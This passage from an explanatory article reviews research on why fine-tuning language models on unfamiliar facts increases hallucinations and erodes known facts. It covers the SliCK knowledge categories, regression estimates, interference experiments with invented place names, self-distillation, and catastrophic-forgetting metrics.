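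Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, at every training length, and the drop was largest after 50 epochs. This doesn't by itself show that the Unknown examples lowered accuracy. All the sets were the same size, so a set with more Unknown examples had fewer Known ones, and the shortage of Known examples might explain the drop.

To separate the two possibilities, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on what was left. A set that was half Unknown shrank to 3,071 examples. At early stopping, the smaller set gave almost the same accuracy as the full one, so the Unknown examples had made little difference by then. After 50 epochs, the full set did worse than the smaller one, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Models trained only on Known examples lost very little accuracy between early stopping and the fiftieth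 epoch, which suggests that long training was harmful mainly when there were new facts to learn.

The Unknown examples are neutral early on because the model has hardly learned them. At early stopping, it answered most of the Known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. For a Known fact, the right answer is already among the answers the model produces, so training only has to make it more likely. The model has to learn an Unknown fact from scratch, from one question and a few words of answer, which takes many more passes. In later epochs, little remains to learn from the Known examples, and most of the new learning comes from the Unknown ones. The same pattern appeared at learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

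This suggests two ways to avoid the damage, stopping training early and filtering out the Unknown examples. Early stopping takes little extra work, but it is harder to use in instruction tuning, where one dataset covers many tasks and the best stopping point for one may be too early or too late for another. Filtering works even with long training, but it requires identifying the Unknown examples first. To do this, SliCK needed more than 15 million generated answers for this dataset, and it only works when there is a short reference answer to compare with. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models applied the idea by keeping their instruction-tuning examples in line with what the models had learned in pretraining.

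### A linear estimate of the damage

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a simple regression to the results from every epoch of every run:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). Learning an Unknown example lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a Known one raises it.

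Take a training set that is half Known and half Unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that at early stopping the model has learned 90% of the Known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones, which is 45% and 5% of the whole set. After 50 epochs it has learned everything. The formula then gives:

$$\text{Early stopping: } 36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.45 - 8.3 \times 0.05 \approx 39.8$$

$$\text{50 epochs: } 36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.50 - 8.3 \times 0.50 = 36.4$$

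The formula predicts a fall of 3.4 points, while the measured accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The size of the predicted fall is roughly right, but both predicted values are two to three points too low. The formula overestimates accuracy for a training set of only Unknown facts, predicting 28.6% after 50 epochs when the measured figure was 25.8%.

The formula also implies that, if all else stays the same, learning 100 Unknown facts lowers accuracy by roughly 0.14 points, or 14 of the 10,481 test questions. The model probably gets more facts wrong than that in total, since the test set contains only a small sample of what it knows. But these figures are averages from a regression, and the model also changes in other ways as training goes on. The evidence that the new facts cause the loss comes from removing them from the training data.

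### Which facts suffer, and which are best to train on

Overall accuracy hides much of the damage, because a third of the test questions were Unknown and the model would have got them wrong anyway. The researchers therefore trained the model on facts from one category at a time and scored each category of test question separately. Each cell shows accuracy at early stopping, then accuracy after 50 epochs.

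| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% |

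The model trained only on Unknown facts did worst. Its accuracy on the 2,464 HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, which raised the number of wrong answers from about 110 to about 1,090. The base model had answered all of these questions correctly under greedy decoding with all ten sets of examples. Training on a realistic mix for the same time lowered accuracy on these questions by only 2.5 points, so the extreme case is better evidence about the mechanism than about ordinary practice.

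The damage also spread to kinds of fact not in the training data. The researchers had set aside questions about seven other relations, after dropping five that were too similar to the training questions (for instance, place of death, which people may guess from place of birth). Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Losses reached 6 points, compared with 14 on the relations in the training data, and the regression coefficients were less than half as large. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the behaviour-cloning argument, since a model that has learned to answer without knowing should do so on any subject. Interference between stored facts could also cause some of this spread.

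Training on Unknown facts does harm, but MaybeKnown facts were better training data than HighlyKnown facts, which the model knows best. Training on MaybeKnown facts instead of HighlyKnown ones raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions by almost ten points and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown questions. The gain on MaybeKnown questions accounts for about 2.5 points of the MaybeKnown training set's 3.1-point overall lead.

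A likely reason is that the model learns little from a HighlyKnown example, because its first choice is already right. With a MaybeKnown fact, the model also gives weight to wrong answers such as Belmopan, and training shifts it toward the right one. The model seems to get better at choosing the right answer in general, since it improves on facts outside the training set. Training only on easy facts may even make the hard ones less accessible. When Kaplan and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions dropped from around 16% to below 5%. These results are hard to explain if fine-tuning teaches only style and format, because all the training sets had the same format.

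Early stopping still matters when fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts alone and raised its test accuracy from 29.9% to 33.0% at the best epoch, but accuracy fell to 30.5% by the end of the 25-epoch run. PaLM 2-S had lost only 0.4 points in 50 epochs on the same kind of data, although the two teams used different training methods and settings.

Li and colleagues then tried to expand the set of usable facts. After the first round, they ran the SliCK test again and trained on the facts now classed as MaybeKnown, including some that had started as WeaklyKnown or Unknown. They mixed in a fifth of the HighlyKnown facts at each epoch to limit forgetting. Accuracy rose again, but only to 33.8%, and further rounds did not improve it. For Llama 3 8B, the first round brought a much larger gain, from 31.6% to 39.2%, and the second raised accuracy to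 39.6%. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting the model to use facts it already partly knows, and the number of those is limited.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Filtering out the Unknown questions discards examples that could have taught the model to recognise what it does not know. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried keeping these questions and changing their answers to "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues had already trained models to refuse unknown questions in R-Tuning (2023), and had found that accuracy improved on the questions the models still answered.

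The experiment used the training set that was half Known and half Unknown. At early stopping, the model with the new labels attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36.3% of all the test questions right (0.587 × 61.8) and 22.4% wrong. The table gives the same calculation for both training sets and both lengths of training.

| Training answer for Unknown questions | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
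|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real answer | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The real answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The model with the new labels answers fewer questions correctly, even though its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 43.0% to 61.8%. At early stopping, the share of questions it answers correctly falls by 6.7 percentage points and the share it answers wrongly falls by 34.6, so it avoids about five wrong answers for each right one it loses. For most uses this is a good trade. There is plenty of room for improvement, since a model that could perfectly identify what it knows would have declined the 57% of questions that the ordinary model got wrong and kept all the right answers.

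Accuracy on attempted questions was 61.8% at both points, and Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the new labels reduce the risk from long training. This is expected, because the training set no longer contains any new facts to learn. But the share of all questions the model got right still fell by 1.9 points, because it declined to answer more often. The labels also have to match what the model doesn't know, which is why Kang and colleagues' randomly placed labels failed.

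### Newer models and longer answers

Gekhman and colleagues tested only PaLM 2-S, partly because the sampling took so much compute. They also used only answers a few words long. Testing a single model matters less now, since Kaplan and colleagues found the same loss of known facts in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided having to guess what a model knows by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people, reworded up to 50 times so that the model would learn the facts. They used half of the 2,000 as a source of known facts for fine-tuning and the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people supplied facts that were certain to be new to the model.

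Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but decided against it. A false birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, would contradict something the model knows rather than add new knowledge. Facts about invented people would avoid this problem but be less realistic, since most new facts in real training data concern subjects the model has already encountered.

When Dang and colleagues replaced all the known facts about one attribute, such as university, with new ones, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half compared with fine-tuning on known facts only. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real Wikidata questions also fell, but by less. These drops occurred within three epochs, fewer than the 5 to 10 at which PaLM 2-S had performed best. A number of epochs that is safe for one model and dataset may therefore not be safe for another, so developers have to monitor accuracy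 on held-out questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning.

Another of their experiments qualifies the linear formula. They replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts about one attribute with new ones. When they kept the remaining known facts in the training data, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply once new facts dominated. When they removed those known facts, accuracy fell sharply even if they had replaced only a small share. The overall share of new facts is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and it matters a great deal whether a kind of fact is wholly new to the model. In the mixed training sets, PaLM 2-S had seen known and new facts of every kind together, which may be why a straight line fitted so well. But neither version included a run with no training examples about the attribute, so some of the loss may come from the missing known facts.

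The order of the training data also matters. Dang and colleagues added known facts to a training set of new ones, so that known facts made up 20% of the total, and compared shuffling them in with putting them at the end. With the known facts at the end, accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on the Wikidata questions was slightly higher than that model's. Even 5% at the end worked much better than 5% shuffled in. A developer who wants a model to learn new facts could use this method without labeling every example as known or new, since a small set of well-known facts would be enough.

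The researchers also put new facts into reasoning exercises, such as working out whether two people studied in the same field. This lowered accuracy on plain factual questions too, including the Wikidata ones. They report that their key findings hold for Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. The largest of these is probably still much smaller than the leading commercial models.

It is less clear whether the results carry over to long answers. In Becker and colleagues' biography experiment, models trained on answers in which they knew half of the claims did hardly better than models trained on answers in which they knew none, which doesn't fit a linear effect. The pattern was the same in their WildHalu test, where 84.7% of the models' claims were true after training on known claims only, 78.7% when half of the claims were known and 79.0% when none were.

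## Why learning new facts damages old ones

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a model that learns new facts in fine-tuning begins to fail on old ones. One, an extension of the behaviour-cloning argument, is that the model learns to answer without recalling anything because every training example rewards an answer. Kaplan and colleagues cite *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that training gradually shifts models toward such ungrounded answers. If this explanation is right, the subject of the new facts should not matter, because they all teach the model to guess.

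Alternatively, the network may run out of storage. It has a fixed number of weights, and once they are nearly full, it can store new facts only by displacing old ones. The model should then forget facts of all kinds, and forget more of them as it learns more new ones.

Kaplan and colleagues favour interference as the explanation. On this view, facts about similar things share internal representations, so changing these representations to teach the model one fact also shifts its answers about similar things. The model should then get worse at recalling old facts about things similar to the ones it is learning about, but retain the rest even if it learns a great many new facts.

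### Forgetting rises with the number of facts learned

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts about places, capitals and artworks. Within two epochs, the model had learned the question format and answered 93% of held-out questions about known facts correctly. This figure fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. A model trained only on known facts stayed at 96%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended at about 85% with the new facts and 95–97% without them.

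They then repeated the training while updating only some of the weights. In the feed-forward networks, they also trained the matrices that expand the input separately from those that compress the result.

| Weights updated | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward, compressing matrix only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward, expanding matrices only | 24.2% | 88.3% |
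| All feed-forward | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |

The more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost. Updating only attention is therefore a simple safeguard for developers who want a model to learn a task but no new facts. (One passage in the paper's appendix states that updating the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, but the paper's figures contradict it.)

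All five versions trained on the same questions and answers, so training on unfamiliar questions was not enough to cause the damage. This is some evidence against the guessing explanation but doesn't refute it, since a model that barely learns the new examples may not learn to guess from them either.

### Invented towns and random identifiers

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place was in. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

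The model learned all the new facts in every case. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on held-out real places by 39 points, while learning identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points, however many the model learned. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented countries or random labels made little difference. Name-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and identifiers by about 4.

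They also made two intermediate versions by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They used cosine similarity to measure how close each kind of name was to real cities inside the base model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Then they trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Name of the new place | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on real places |
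|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The storage explanation fits these results poorly, because a million identifiers should take up about as much of the network's capacity as a million names. But the experiment may never have come close to filling that capacity. Picking one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million answers amount to roughly a megabyte, and the model has 1.5 billion weights. A shortage of space did not cause these losses, but it could still matter in a fuller model.

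The guessing explanation is harder to rule out. Identifiers look nothing like place names, so the model could learn to guess when given an identifier and still recall real places as before. If guessing spread only to names that look like those in the new facts, it would produce the same graded pattern as interference. The results do count against the idea that learning any new fact teaches the model to guess in general.

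Another measurement favours interference as the explanation. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the model's internal representations of held-out real places moved during training, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. In the first epoch they moved by about 5%, whether the new places were labelled with identifiers or with name-like words. The shift then stayed at about 5% with identifiers but grew to 11% with name-like words. If the model had only learned a habit of guessing, there would be no particular reason to expect this difference.

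### An associative memory

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of how a network stores facts. In this model, each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. A single matrix stores all the facts, and multiplying it by a subject's key gives a score for every answer:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

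Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

$$s_y(x) = \sum_{x'} (u_y \cdot u_{f(x')})\,(k_{x'} \cdot k_x)$$

The keys in real models overlap, so every stored fact has some influence on the answers about similar subjects. If all the keys were at right angles, every term except the subject's own would be zero and facts could not interfere with each other.

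Training on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, raises the score of the right answer and lowers the others in proportion to the probability $p_y$ the model gives them. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top, \qquad \bar u_j = \sum_y p_y(x_j)\,u_y$$

To find the effect on an old fact about subject $x_h$, multiply this change by the old subject's key:

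$$u_y^\top \Delta W\,k_{x_h} = \eta\,\bigl[u_y \cdot (u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\bigr]\,\bigl(k_{x_j} \cdot k_{x_h}\bigr)$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, the old fact is safe, however large the update.

A memory with two dimensions shows how this works. Let Italy be $(1, 0)$ and Greece $(0, 1)$, and suppose the memory holds one fact, that Milan is in Italy, with the key $(1, 0)$. Milan then scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. The new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, and Bergadena's key is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Before training, it scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, which corresponds to probabilities of 69% and 31%. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives

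$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.69 \\ 0.69 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Bergadena now scores 0.11 for Italy and 0.69 for Greece, so the memory has learned the new fact. But Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.8 with Milan's, so the update also moved Milan's scores by 0.8 × 0.69 ≈ 0.55. Milan now scores 0.45 for Italy and 0.55 for Greece, which makes Greece the memory's answer.

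If the new place is an identifier with the key $(0.1, 0.995)$, the same step stores the fact that this place is in Greece, but its key's overlap with Milan's is only 0.1. Milan ends up with 0.95 for Italy and 0.05 for Greece.

Real learning rates are far smaller, so the damage builds up over many steps and many facts. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the model is less likely to forget an old fact when this ratio is larger:

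$$\frac{m_h\sqrt{d}}{\eta\sqrt{S_h}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_{j} (k_{x_j}\cdot k_{x_h})^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival before fine-tuning. Forgetting should increase with the number of new facts and their overlap with the old fact, and decrease with the lead. This fits their finding that held-out facts Qwen 2.5 1.5B had known less securely (MaybeKnown, in the SliCK test) lost about 21 points, compared with 13 for HighlyKnown facts, both measured from before fine-tuning.

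The formula is less reliable when both the number of facts and the kind of name change. Going by the average similarities in the table above, $S_h$ is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers (a million times 0.45²) and cannot exceed 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they did about 4 points of damage and the name-like places did 10. This may be because raw cosine similarity overstates the overlap, since a network's internal vectors often share a large component whatever the text.

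The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, although Kaplan and colleagues measured the keys and found that they move. They call the account qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

### Staying close to an earlier version of the model

If new facts do harm by shifting the scores of other answers, a penalty on such shifts should help. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on the full mix of known and new facts, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

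$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\bigr)$$

The training text is still the given answers. (Another method of the same name trains the model on text it samples itself.)

The model can still learn new facts while the penalty pulls it toward its old predictions. With $\lambda = 1$ and no temperature scaling, the loss is lowest when the model's prediction is the average of the copy's prediction and certainty in the new answer. For Bergadena, the copy gives Greece 31%, so the loss is lowest when the model gives it about 66%. That is enough to make Greece the model's first choice, while ordinary SFT would keep pushing the probability toward 100%. The researchers used a temperature of 0.5, which changes the exact numbers but not the principle.

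With this penalty, accuracy on held-out known facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. The table compares self-distillation with methods that restrict changes to the weights, each at its best setting.

| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from the copy's weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
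| Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that matter most for known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

With a much stronger weight penalty, elastic weight consolidation kept 86.9% of the known facts, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

One reason can be seen in the associative memory, where the size of an update depends only on the new fact because the old subject's key does not appear in $\Delta W$. In the two-dimensional example, the updates for Bergadena and the identifier have sizes of 0.98 and 0.74, but the first changes Milan's scores ten times as much as the second. A penalty on size therefore restrains harmless updates almost as much as harmful ones. Self-distillation instead limits how much the scores change, which is where the interference takes effect. It does so only on the training questions,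 but Kaplan and colleagues argue that the protection extends to similar subjects because they share representations.

In a test that supports this reading, they applied the penalty only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, and forgetting was about 3 points. When they used 76 random tokens instead, forgetting stayed at about 10 points, the same as in standard SFT. Reducing forgetting seems to depend on preserving the relative standing of plausible answers, such as other countries.

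The researchers also tried 15,000 ordinary instruction examples from the public Alpaca dataset. They measured forgetting on 229 factual questions that the base model had answered reliably in the SliCK test.

| Training on Alpaca | Factual accuracy after five epochs | Preferred over reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
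| Attention only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Standard SFT reached 86.9% after three epochs and then fell to 79.5%, a loss of 7.4 points, or about 17 questions. Compared with the base model, the loss is only about six questions. The result is consistent with the controlled experiments, but it is too small to show how much forgetting ordinary instruction tuning causes. The preference scores come from 200 instructions, and the base model's score varied by 2 points between runs, so standard SFT and self-distillation are about equal on that measure.

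### New facts that surface in the wrong place

In the Milan example, the model loses the old fact because training makes "Greece" a more likely answer. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of increase directly in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, many of them fanciful, each built around one of 12 keywords. One text associates joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on it also gave vermilion as the colour of polluted water, sand and human skin.

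Each text's priming score is the average ratio of its keyword's probability after training to its probability before, measured on prompts with the same theme as the text. The best predictor of this score was how surprising the keyword had been in its text. Training caused clear priming when the model had given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and very little otherwise. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and in PaLM 2 it appeared after only three exposures to a text. Priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as a question about countries after a text about colours, which fits the idea that new facts mainly affect similar contexts.

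It is less clear why surprise matters. A surprising word takes a larger total change to the model to learn, and a larger change should spill over more. Priming should then increase as the model learns the text. This happened in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism.

They did show that the surprise of a keyword contributes to priming. They rewrote the 48 texts that caused the most priming so that intermediate ideas led up to the keyword, which made it less surprising. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original texts.

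Discarding the largest 8% of the weight updates worked even better in PaLM 2, reducing priming by a median of 96% without impairing memory of the text. This is compatible with the poor results of weight penalties in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, because a penalty holds back all updates, while this method removes only the largest ones.

The two teams also measured different things. A keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a priming score of 100, yet the model would still almost never generate it. Sun and colleagues checked for wider damage by testing next-word prediction on Wikipedia, which is a weak test of whether a model has lost particular facts.

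### When the model attends less to the name

Fine-tuning on facts a model has already seen can also make it less factual. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that models fine-tuned on obscure facts answer factual questions less accurately than models fine-tuned on well-known ones. In their simulations, this happened even though the model had seen every fact in pretraining and could still recall it in the original format.

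Their explanation starts from two ways to answer a question about someone's occupation. The model can recall the answer from the person's name, or it can use the word "occupation" and say "actor", which is plausible for almost anyone. In a one-layer transformer, the score of each answer is a weighted sum of what these two parts of the question contribute:

$$\text{score}(y) = \alpha\,\text{name}(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{wording}(y)$$

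where $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the name. Suppose the wording contributes 2 to "actor", and a famous painter's name contributes 3 to "painter". The right answer wins if $3\alpha > 2(1-\alpha)$, that is, if $\alpha$ is above 0.4. If an obscure painter's name contributes only 1, $\alpha$ has to be above 0.67. A fall in attention from 0.7 to 0.5 would therefore lose the obscure painter but not the famous one, although the weights still link both names to the right answer.

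Ghosal and colleagues prove that each training step in this simple network shifts attention toward whichever part of the question better predicts the answer. For an obscure fact, that part is often the wording rather than the name. All questions of the same kind share that wording, so attention to the name falls for all of them. Training on well-known facts instead increases attention to the name.

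They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on questions whose answer was always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set covered well-known subjects and the other covered obscure ones. On test questions with different answers, the model got 44.5% right after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. As the theory predicts, the model trained on obscure subjects attended less to the subject's name, and most of the gap came from less popular test subjects. But the base model scored 20.1% without fine-tuning, so even the obscure facts helped overall, probably by teaching the question format.

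These results may be compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that MaybeKnown facts are better training data than HighlyKnown ones, although the two seem to conflict. Ghosal and colleagues sorted facts by popularity, and the popular half of a dataset probably contains many facts that a 7-billion-parameter model only sometimes gets right.

Dang and colleagues found the same shift in attention when the facts were entirely new. In experiments with invented people, they measured attention to the person's name as the model began its answer. As the share of new facts about one attribute rose, accuracy and attention to names both fell, and both fell faster when the training data contained no known facts about that attribute.

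One experiment tested whether the shift causes the errors by penalizing changes to the output of the attention layers. The penalty greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on both questions about the affected attribute and real Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy was better. The penalty may therefore work partly by limiting change in general, as self-distillation does.

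The freezing experiment is also hard to reconcile with attention as the main cause. Updating only the feed-forward weights caused nearly all of the forgetting, and updating only the attention weights caused almost none. But attention also depends on the representations it receives from the feed-forward layers, so changes to those layers can redirect it. Half of the facts in that experiment were also well known, and according to Ghosal and colleagues' theory, such facts restore attention to the name. Weaker attention may therefore be partly a result of interference and partly an additional cause of errors.

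Attention also recovered when Dang and colleagues put a small set of known facts at the end of training, a method they call KnownPatch. Accuracy on an attribute, such as university, improved substantially even when the patch contained no facts about that attribute. This suggests that the patch restores a general way of answering from the name.

### Similar names and similar wording

Similar names cannot explain all of the damage. Dang and colleagues gave every invented person an English first name and a Chinese surname. When they replaced the birth years in the training data with those of new people, accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%, although the names were just as similar and the answers were also years. The known death years still in the training data probably gave some protection.

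This damage also occurred in larger models. After one epoch of training in which every fact about an attribute was new, Qwen3-8B lost 81% of its accuracy on that attribute and Qwen2.5-32B lost 74%.

The researchers then used reasoning questions about the same people to test the role of wording. They trained a model on new facts with one set of questions, such as "Who died first?", and tested it on known people with reworded versions. One version, "Who died later?", uses nearly the same words but has a different meaning. Another, a request to identify the person who died at an earlier date, has the same meaning in different words. The table shows how much accuracy the model lost compared with one trained on known facts.

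| Wording of the test question | Meaning | Tokens shared with the training question | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

Shared words mattered far more than shared meaning. This also helps explain why new facts in reasoning exercises harmed performance on plain factual questions more than on other reasoning exercises. The plain questions shared more words with the training text.

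Dang and colleagues conclude that similar wording spreads the errors, while Kaplan and colleagues emphasise similar names. Both can be right, because each team varied one factor and held the other roughly constant. Kaplan and colleagues used the same question throughout and found little harm when the names were random identifiers. When Dang and colleagues varied the wording but kept the same style of name, the harm was much smaller. Severe damage may therefore require similar names and similar wording together. This would fit the associative-memory account if the key represents the whole question and not only the name, but a proper test would have to vary both factors in a single experiment.

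Gekhman and colleagues found that new facts also damaged recall of other relations, such as who founded a company, and took this as a sign of learned guessing. Overlap could also explain the damage, because names of towns, people and companies share many tokens and the questions share common phrases. The identifier experiment makes a general habit of guessing less likely to be the main cause, but Kaplan and colleagues trained and tested on a single relation, so it does not settle what damages recall of other relations. The experiment used only the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Dang and colleagues' main wording test used a model of the same size.

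The guessing explanation may still be right about a different failure. A model could keep every fact it knew and still become more willing to answer questions it should decline. Training on a million random identifiers might cause this, but Kaplan and colleagues would not have detected it, because they counted only the known facts that the model lost. Kang and colleagues' experiments with "I don't know" labels are better evidence on this failure, because they measured how often models abstained when they did not know the answer.

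## How fine-tuning on one topic after another loses earlier knowledge

Developers often fine-tune a model several times, for example on legal documents, then on medical questions, then on recent news. The training data for each stage usually includes nothing from the earlier stages, so the training loss does not increase when the model forgets what it learned from them. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in small neural networks in 1989, and researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

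Luo, Yang and colleagues studied this forgetting in language models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2023). They tested general abilities such as reasoning and found that models forgot less when the instruction data was more diverse. Much of the later research also measures skills such as coding or arithmetic, which a model can get worse at without losing any facts. Researchers who tested facts directly have found severe losses, and the training methods that best protect skills do not protect facts as well.

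### Scoring what a model has lost

The usual forgetting score is the model's accuracy on the old task before the new training, minus its accuracy on the same questions afterwards:

$$F = A_{\text{old}}(\text{before}) - A_{\text{old}}(\text{after})$$

*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) reports an extreme case in which SFT on a new task cut a Mistral model's accuracy on an old task from 100% to 5.43%, a forgetting score of 94.57 points. Replay, which mixes examples from the old task into the new training data, reduced the score to 2.17 points, and the model learned the new task just as well. On a separate set of questions with a stricter test of the response, accuracy with replay still fell from 100% to 73.96%. The old task was a behaviour the model had acquired, so these figures are not evidence about facts.

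For a longer sequence, researchers use backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy on each task with the accuracy just after the model learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j<K}\bigl(R_{Kj} - R_{jj}\bigr)$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks and $R_{ij}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Suppose a model learns law, medicine and news in that order. Right after it learns each topic, its accuracy is 90% on law and 80% on medicine. By the end, these have fallen to 60% and 70%. Backward transfer is then (−30 − 10) / 2 = −20 points. The average excludes news because no training followed it.

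### When a new task pushes the weights the wrong way

A gradient gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest as the weights change, and each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. If $\theta$ stands for the weights after the old task, one step on the new task with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

For a small step, the change in the old task's loss is roughly the old gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

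$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta') - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\cdot(\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step also improves the old task. If they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises. Take a model with two weights, an old gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1:

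| New gradient | Dot product with the old gradient | Change in the old loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | −3 | +0.3 |

In the associative memory described earlier, one factor in this dot product is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, which is why learning about Bergadena disturbed the memory's answer about Milan.

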